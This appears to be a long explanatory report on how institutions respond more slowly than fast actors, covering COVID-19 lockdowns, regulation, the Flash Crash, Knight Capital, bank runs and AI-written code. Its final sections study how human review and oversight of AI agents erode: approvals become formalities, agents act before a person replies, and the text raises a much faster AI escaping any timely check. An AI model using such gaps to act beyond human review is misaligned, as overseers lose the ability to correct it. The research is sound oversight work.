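The Defense Department has a faster route, which is meant to take no more than five years, but a project approved sooner can still have to wait for the engineering. Of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 relied on immature technology. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. A programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines also started on the fast route but is now expected to take 14 years in total.

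### Acting earlier in the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic gives better evidence on the harm caused by delay, because many governments faced the same threat within a few weeks and chose from similar measures. Infections were also growing exponentially. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated how many deaths earlier action would have prevented in the United States. They modelled the spread of the virus within and between counties, fitted the model to reported cases and deaths up to 3 May 2020, and then ran it again with the same fall in transmission one or two weeks earlier. In a preliminary version released that May, acting one week earlier prevented about 36,000 of some 65,000 deaths in the model (55%), and acting two weeks earlier prevented about 54,000 (83%).

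The UK's official COVID-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion for England. The prime minister announced a lockdown on 23 March 2020. The Inquiry's November 2025 report described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. It cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48%. It also found that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

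The figure of 23,000 lives saved is uncertain. It matches a model by Knock and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London, in which an earlier lockdown reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The plausible range for deaths under the earlier lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of lives saved could be from about 10,000 to 33,000.

The main dispute is over how much governments' decisions mattered, since people also changed their behaviour on their own. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections in the UK were probably already falling before the lockdown. In the United States, the economists Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone data to compare nearby areas with different rules. Customer visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

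These findings weaken the case that the date of a legal order decided the outcome, but not the case that early changes in behaviour saved lives. It is unclear whether people would have stayed at home a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths. The models also stop in the spring or early summer of 2020, so some of the people counted as saved might have died in a later wave. They include no comparison between deaths and the harm from closing schools and businesses.

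Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) studied when the mostly wealthy members of the OECD adopted measures such as school closures and limits on gatherings. Most adopted them within about two weeks of one another in March 2020, despite large differences in their circumstances, and governments tended to follow what other countries had done. Countries with stronger democratic institutions reacted more slowly, which supports the idea that democratic checks take time, but they were also more strongly influenced by other countries. The study did not test whether the countries that acted first had fewer deaths as a result.

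### Why some delay is deliberate

Constitutions and laws are often designed to slow governments down. *Federalist* No. 62 (1788), usually attributed to James Madison, defended a second chamber partly because a single large assembly is prone to sudden passions. Public comment lets people outside government point out mistakes, and judicial review lets them challenge an agency that has ignored the law. The 60-day wait for major US rules gives Congress time to reject a rule before businesses spend money complying with it.

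The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when collective players such as parties are more united internally.

Suppose three bodies must agree on a budget. They want 40, 50 and 60, and each accepts only changes that bring the budget closer to what it wants. If the current budget is 30, all three will accept an increase to 40. If it is 45, it stays there, because the first body blocks any increase and the other two block any cut. Adding a fourth body that wants 55 would make no difference, because 55 is between what the others want. A fourth body that wants 20 would block even the increase from 30. The number of bodies therefore matters less than how far apart they are. The theory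 predicts which changes can pass, but not how long the bargaining will take.

A second chamber also works like a second approver in the model of Sah and Stiglitz. If each chamber independently passes 90% of good bills and 20% of bad ones, the two together pass 81% of good bills but only 4% of bad ones. The gain is smaller when the same party controls both, because the chambers are then likely to make the same mistakes.

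### Protection or obstruction

One of the best-known examples of useful delay is the American review of the sedative thalidomide. From 1960, the drug regulator Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve it without better safety data. By late 1961, while approval was still on hold, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of affected children were born in countries that had allowed its sale. But one success does not show how often delay helps, and patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than those a drug has injured.

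Public comments seem to improve at least some rules. US agencies can skip advance comment in an emergency, and GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 55 major rules that they issued quickly in response to COVID-19. Those rules were less likely than others to include information on their economic effects. In an earlier study, GAO found that when agencies issued a rule without advance notice, they often sought comments afterward and frequently amended or finalized the rule in response.

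The evidence for the 60-day wait is weaker. Congress has overturned 42 rules since 1996, according to GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026), but it can do so before or after a rule takes effect. Agencies also allowed less than 60 days, without claiming an exception, for 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025.

Critics say that environmental lawsuits mainly obstruct projects. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* found that forest management projects attract most of the suits under NEPA. It describes one delayed project that would have removed flammable material from a forest that later burned, and argues that the work could have greatly reduced the damage. If so, the delay harmed the environment that the law is meant to protect. However, the institute chose this example to support its argument, and a single case doesn't show how often delays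 cause such harm.

The Center for Progressive Reform replies that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over the whole life of a project. Financing, local opposition and supply problems can also delay projects. Bagley finds strong support for the view that federal permitting slows infrastructure substantially, but no reliable estimate of how much. Both sides could be partly right, because most federal actions pass quickly through the simplest kind of review, while a few large projects bear most of the burden.

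### Governments as responders

The procedures that limit a government's power also slow its efforts to restrain others. A regulator has to notice a problem, establish that it has the authority to intervene, and then act. These steps mostly happen one after another, and any of them can be the main source of delay.

The government confirmed England's first COVID-19 cases on 31 January 2020 and announced a lockdown 52 days later. The regulations took effect only three days after that, because a 1984 law already allowed ministers to impose restrictions without a prior vote in Parliament. Most of the delay therefore came from recognizing the danger and deciding how to respond, and removing veto players would have saved very little time.

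Governments can also create new authority quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress created a loan programme for small businesses and told the Small Business Administration to write the rules without advance notice. Lenders began taking applications a week after the president signed the law. The agency's inspector general later estimated that about $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent, though the agency said this was too high. Much of the programme's weakness was in its checks on borrowers, so public comment on the rules might not have prevented it.

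Without such an emergency, a regulator is much slower than a fast company. Eisenhardt's fast firms made strategic decisions in 2.8 months on average. A US agency responding to such a decision with a major rule would spend about nine months on the reviews, the comment period and the final wait alone. If it needed a new law, it would have to wait for Congress first. A regulator that thinks as fast as a company may therefore still fall behind.

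Delay matters less if the regulator can still undo the harm. An agency can fine a company years after an offence, and a court can order the company to stop selling a product. A late response fails when the money is gone, people have died or the company has become too powerful to restrain. Bank supervisors in 2023 and leaders in military crises had far less time to decide than ordinary rulemaking takes.

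### Comparing decisions of different difficulty

Average durations are a poor measure of an agency's efficiency. Between 2010 and 2018, the Federal Bureau of Prisons took an average of 0.8 years to complete an environmental impact statement, and the Federal Highway Administration took 7.4. But the Bureau of Prisons completed only two, and a highway can cross many towns, rivers and properties, each of which can give rise to separate objections.

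Changes in the average completion time can also mislead. Suppose an agency completes ten simple impact statements in two years each and ten difficult ones in five, for an average of 3.5 years. A reform then moves the simple projects to assessments, which take one year, and cuts the difficult statements to 4.5 years. Every project now finishes sooner, but the average time for an impact statement rises by a year because only the difficult ones are left.

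The official median fell to 2.2 years for statements completed in 2024, whenever they began, but this figure leaves out unfinished reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality suggests following all reviews that begin in a given year, including unfinished ones, to measure the effect of reforms more accurately. This method would still miss projects that developers never proposed, or redesigned in advance, because they expected a long review.

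## Markets and bank runs that moved faster than supervisors

US agencies can spend years on a single rule, while a stock exchange's computers match a buyer with a seller in far less than a second. Trading firms let software make many of their decisions, which makes markets the clearest exception to Bostrom's remark that human-run organizations work on human timescales. Exchanges also keep precise records, so researchers can see what happened when trading moved faster than the people in charge of it could respond.

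### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in less than half an hour. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index fell 573 points, or about 5.5%, in roughly five minutes after 2:42 p.m.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, published a joint report about five months later. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary. Shares were already falling that day over worries about Greek government debt. A mutual fund company then began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on its shares. These contracts, known as E-Minis, follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

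| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell contracts they have just bought, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
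| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares trade for a penny and others for as much as $100,000 |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in large volumes but hold little for long, passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the trading volume. The fund company's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price, so it began to sell faster too. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If volume rises to 40,000 because traders resell the same contracts to one another, it sells 3,600, although there are no new buyers. The company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours on an earlier occasion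 when people entered some of the orders by hand.

Some traders dispute this explanation. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the market data company Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing futures orders he meant to cancel, and US prosecutors argued that he contributed to the crash. These disputes are about what started the fall, not the timing of the pause and the recovery.

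The five-second pause probably helped mainly by letting software reset and buy orders build up, and much less by giving people time to think, since a person can read only about 20 words in that time. The E-Mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes, according to Duffy (2010), who testified for the exchange's owner, CME. The fund's program was still selling during those minutes, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. But prices had also fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, and one event isn't enough to tell how much of the recovery the pause caused. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if big news broke.

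Other automatic pauses made things worse because they mostly removed buyers, whereas CME's pause had stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 many of these systems stopped together. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares. Meanwhile, orders to sell at any price kept arriving. With the usual buyers gone, some of these orders matched placeholder bids of a penny, which firms post only because exchange rules require them to quote a price.

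That evening, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. They let less extreme trades stand, so an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost control of its trading software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. Knight had since moved the code that stopped the function once it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of shares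 it didn't want and lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw the unwanted holdings building up as soon as the market opened, but they spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error, starting at about 8:01 a.m. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

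Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted holdings collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The holdings, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

### Price swings too brief for people

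Both of these episodes lasted long enough for people to notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for much shorter ones. They found 18,520 cases from 2006 to 2011 in which a US share price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that the king is in checkmate, and few people can notice a warning and physically respond in less than a second. A 2012 version of *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* reports that price swings lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of swings longer than a second also followed a regular statistical pattern, which broke down when the researchers included shorter ones. Johnson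 and colleagues took this as a sign that people stop taking part in the market at such speeds and only machines trade. In their model, very fast programs have to be simple, so many of them use the same strategy and push the price in the same direction.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, give a simpler explanation. They found 5,529 such swings lasting no more than two seconds in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order, which a person could have placed, had moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. Thinly traded shares were more vulnerable because a large order used up all the offers near the current price. Their data recorded times only to the second, which makes it harder to rule out a rapid exchange between machines.

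Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used more precise data and also concluded that a momentary shortage of offers mattered most. They found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 in samples of 100 heavily traded US shares. However, 444 of the 2021 swings were in American Airlines shares on a single day of frenzied trading, so the increase does not show a steady trend.

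The evidence for the simpler cause is stronger, but even a swing that starts with one careless person is over before anyone else can step in. Prices also don't always correct quickly. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the swings reversed completely within the next 100 trades.

### Why a few microseconds are worth money

When E-Mini futures rise in Chicago, a fund in New York that holds the same 500 companies is worth more too, but for a moment a firm is still offering the fund's shares at the old price. That firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to accept it. An exchange normally handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so a lead of a few microseconds (millionths of a second) decides who wins. If nine equally fast firms are trying to accept the offer, the firm that made it will be too late nine times out of ten. It has to cover these losses by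 charging a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay for.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for speed to the design of the market. Price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same index lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Firms had to keep buying faster equipment to compete. Johnson and colleagues mention a transatlantic cable that a company was building to save 5 milliseconds.

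Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than a rival would benefit only if news arrived so close to an auction that the rival couldn't get an order in on time. With auctions every 100,000 microseconds, that would happen for about one in 10,000 pieces of news. If several firms wanted the same shares, the one that offered the best price would get them. In a letter to the CFTC, they added that such auctions would attract more offers at each price and so make sudden swings less likely, which fits the finding that swings happen when offers are scarce.

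Trading races are hard to measure because ordinary market data show only the winners. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used data that also included the losers' messages. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 days of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each of the largest companies' shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and together made up about 20% of trading volume.

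The average race was worth only about half the smallest permitted price step. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, and that ending them would make immediate trades 17% cheaper. They put the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, but that figure extrapolates from a few weeks of trading in London to very different exchanges.

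Auctions every tenth of a second would reduce this waste, but they would still be too fast for human traders to return to the market. Six would take place within a chess grandmaster's reaction time of 650 milliseconds. Exchanges have not widely adopted the idea. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long matched orders in auctions several seconds apart, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

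Depositors can also move faster than bank supervisors, even without trading software. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. The next day depositors withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on 10 March, largely from requests it had already received. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

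Each Silicon Valley Bank depositor could decide without a meeting or anyone else's signature, so thousands could act at the same time, even though they thought no faster than bank customers in 2008. They warned one another on social media and in private messages, and moved money online. Almost all the deposits were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000, so anyone who waited risked a loss. Jonathan Rose, a Federal Reserve economist, compared the run with earlier ones and cautioned against attributing its speed to new technology alone. Large depositors could already move money electronically during the 1984 run on Continental Illinois, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers were unusually closely connected.

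The Federal Reserve supervised the bank, and its own review, led by Michael Barr and published in April 2023, was critical of that supervision. Examiners had seen weaknesses in how the bank handled rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Fed staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

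The Federal Reserve was slowest before the run, when it had months or years to act. During the run, faster supervisors could have done little without better preparation. The Federal Reserve can lend to a troubled bank that pledges assets as security, but Silicon Valley Bank had not tested this arrangement in 2022 and could not move enough assets in time.

Supervisors acted quickly once the bank had closed. By Sunday evening, the government had guaranteed all the bank's deposits and the Federal Reserve had announced a new lending programme for other banks. Over the weekend, officials had more than two days when most customers couldn't move money, compared with CME's five-second pause in the Flash Crash.

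### Whether halts work

After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a new trading rule in five weeks, far less time than federal rulemaking ordinarily takes. If a large company's shares moved 10% within five minutes, trading in them would halt for five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this rule with moving price limits. Trades cannot take place outside the limits, and trading halts if the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds.

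A halt gives people time to check whether news or a mistake has moved a price, but it can also deprive them of other prices they need for that check. On 24 August 2015, the new limits caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, and they could not do this reliably when some of those shares had stopped trading. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

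A trading halt may even hasten a fall in prices. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% drop in a leading share index and for the rest of the day after a 7% drop. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains that as the price nears a limit, investors who fear being unable to sell later can push it to the limit sooner by selling at once.

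US market-wide halts, which begin at a 7% fall, worked better in March 2020. They stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days, and prices did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of those days. An industry group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended, although the exchanges were judging their own rules. The gap between limits may explain some of the difference. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end the day's trading, so investors had good reason to sell quickly.

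None of these cases shows what prices would have done without a halt. But they suggest that a halt is most useful when it covers everything people need to trade together and when trading doesn't resume with prices just short of the next limit.

### What made recovery possible

The Flash Crash did little lasting damage partly because the exchanges could cancel trades. They knew who had traded with whom, and in 2010 buyers and sellers did not exchange money and shares until three business days after a trade. Everyone also knew the prices at 2:40, which gave them an agreed point to return to. But cancelling a trade takes away the other side's gain. In Knight's case, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks and left the firm with most of its losses. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

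Central authority also helped, because CME could stop every E-Mini trade at once and California could close a bank. No one has that power over a cyberattack that crosses several countries or a conflict between states. Stopping a cyberattack also would not make stolen files secret again.

Speed among trading firms stayed fairly even. In Aquilina and colleagues' data, six firms accounted for over 80% of race wins and losses, so the fastest firms had rivals that could respond within microseconds. This supports part of the claim that rivals of equal speed check one another. But on 6 May 2010, many firms that were fast enough to buy chose to withdraw because they didn't understand what was happening. A single AI system much faster than everyone else would have no rival able to respond in time.

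The automatic brakes also needed something simple to measure, such as a price that had fallen 7% or an account that had passed $2 million. It is much harder to write a limit for a harmful plan whose steps each look ordinary.

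## Firms where AI writes and people approve

Trading firms let software make decisions without a person. Software companies more often have AI write code that a person then approves, so only the writing speeds up. Their systems record every step, so researchers can measure how long each one takes.

Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a product's code. A colleague reads the change, may comment or ask for revisions, and approves it. The change then merges into the product.

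### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company with several hundred engineers that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit how much anyone used them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

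The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed at the time of the announcement and didn't come close to doubling until the tenth month after it.

Early adopters of AI were already much more productive than developers who didn't use it, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person first used AI. They then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while coworkers without AI go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has risen by a factor of 1.5 and the coworkers' by a factor of 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a gain of 25% (1.5/1.2 = 1.25).

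This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that adopters' output would have changed in line with their colleagues' if they had not adopted AI. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

By this method, output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and by about 46% in total at their April 2026 level of use. Stricter versions, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave smaller and less certain estimates. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose among both users and non-users. Better AI reviewers, or AI tools missing from the usage logs, could explain some of that rise, so He and colleagues place the effect of AI between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

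The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's developers together produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. By the queueing formula, a reviewer who was already busy more than half the time could not keep up with twice as many requests at the same pace, so something about the reviews had to change.

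| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people's capacity for detailed review hardly grew. Comments are an imperfect measure, though, because a reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong may not leave one.

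Throughput doubled, but decision times did not improve to match. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision.

At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged changes took at least 66 hours each, but that threshold later fell. For changes that a person commented on, the threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company became faster overall by sending fewer changes through detailed human review, which remained slower than before.

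The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. Developers don't revert a change because of a defect they haven't found, and code that no person has read may be harder to repair a year later.

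He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case for AI. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

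The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a finished version that people can install.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
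|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by up to 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by 30%. Comparing commits with releases slightly overstates the gap, because autonomous agents can add commits but cannot publish releases. Without the agents, commits rose by about 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a wide gap.

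Developers may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two non-AI products. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the 109% for interactive agents. AI also tends to write wordier code, which inflates the count of lines. But the effect also shrinks from stage to stage with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion.

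The gap continues after release. By April 2026, developers were releasing about 100,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before agents spread. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had no more time to find and try them, and the data don't show which.

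### How poorly AI replaces human effort

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing or testing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the stage needs them in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Above one, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. The estimate for software is 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

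If AI multiplies the first input by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by:

Gain = (w × A^r + 1 − w)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight of the input that AI increases, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is 0.25, r is −3.

As an illustration, give the two inputs equal weight, so that w is 0.5. This is not the paper's own calibration. If AI multiplies its input by 2.8, the result is:

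(0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.24

Using 2.8 times as much AI input raises output by about 24%. With unlimited AI input, the first term disappears and output rises by a factor of 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so even infinitely productive AI would add only 26%. After that, output can grow only in proportion to human effort, so 10% more reviewing would give 10% more output.

The paper's calibration uses a weight of 0.75 and applies the formula once for each stage after coding. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code, it gives gains of 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). The match is good, but Demirer and colleagues chose the weight and the elasticity to fit these same results, and they call the exercise suggestive.

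The ceiling also depends on people doing the same amount of work at each later stage, but developers who save time on writing can spend some of it on review, which would raise the ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling becomes 1/(1 − w), the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law.

When Demirer and colleagues applied the calibration to interactive agents, it predicted much smaller gains in commits and pull requests than they had measured. They infer that agents help directly with those later stages. Autonomous agents also create pull requests themselves, which fits the finding that they increase pull requests more than commits. The human bottleneck therefore moves towards the end of the process as the tools improve.

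Demirer suggests that companies respond by moving people to the late stages, such as merging and releasing. In an interview with Eastwood (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*), Demirer also recommends smaller teams, which need less coordination.

### Human review in open-source AI projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their code reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined such projects at 224 organizations, many of them prominent AI developers. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

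The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Much of this fall may come from the growth in code. With 2.8 times as much code and 36% to 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments would stay about the same or rise slightly. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it resembles the flat number of commented reviews at He and colleagues' company.

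People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each contributor equally.

Human review dropped most clearly among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, mostly by automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later. Among repositories that were active throughout, the later rate was about 40%, so part of the drop reflects a changing mix of projects.

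### Approval without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approval becomes a formality once requests arrive much faster than people can understand them. For example, a reviewer who has ten hours a week for reviews and needs 20 minutes to understand a change can review 30 changes a week. If agents submit 60, the reviewer has ten minutes for each, and if they submit 600, one minute. The reviewer's name still appears on every approval, but no one with the authority to approve a change understands it.

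They expect more automated testing to make this worse. A busy reviewer will tend to rely on the message that all tests have passed, which takes a second to read, and look at the code less often. The tests may be accurate and still not cover what matters.

Romanchuk and Bondar's paper is a theoretical argument without data, and He and colleagues' results support only part of it. Approvals without comment per reviewer doubled, as the argument predicts. But AI-written changes attracted slightly more human comments than similar changes by the same author, so reviewers had not simply stopped reading them. The shift was also gradual, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar expect review to stop working fairly abruptly beyond some threshold.

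One proposal is to make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or a whole system. To test whether that person understands the work, Bodkin and colleagues suggest having independent auditors pick parts of it and question the person, who could not use AI to answer. If a quarter of all projects would fail such an audit, auditing 17 at random would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of them.

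Handing code review to AI may not be enough to reduce the load on people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. The most overloaded teams may have been the keenest to use it, which could hide a real benefit. Developers found AI review more useful when the company set aside resources for review, when developers checked their changes more before submitting them, and when reviewers focused on what mattered most.

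### Agents that carry on while a person thinks

A reviewer who understands the work may still answer too late. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a team of AI agents develops software and writes its own rules for working together. Four members of the research team who had not worked on the design tried two ways of taking part in such an organization. In one, they had to make sense of the agents' tasks and records largely on their own. In the other, an AI secretary summarized the work and brought them only what needed their attention.

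The secretary made the organization easier to follow, but people were still slower than the agents. The agents kept working while a person read the evidence and considered a decision. Sometimes another agent with enough authority settled the matter before the person replied.

The person could pause the agents, but this slowed the whole organization to human speed until the decision came. Du and colleagues suggest compromises, such as waiting only before actions that can't be undone, or letting another member decide after a deadline. A deadline keeps the work moving, but a person who answers too late is treated as having consented. The trial had only four participants, all colleagues of the designers, so it shows that this problem can occur but not how often.

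Letting agents work while they wait may also lead them to ask more questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one busy person. An agent with plenty of other work loses little by asking early, since it can do that work while it waits. But if every agent asks early, the person receives more questions.

### Whether people remain the limit

One reading of these studies is that people set a firm limit on what AI can add. Large increases in code led to much smaller increases in releases, and the number of changes each reviewer commented on hardly changed. If companies keep requiring a person to understand each change, faster AI will mostly lengthen the queue of changes awaiting review.

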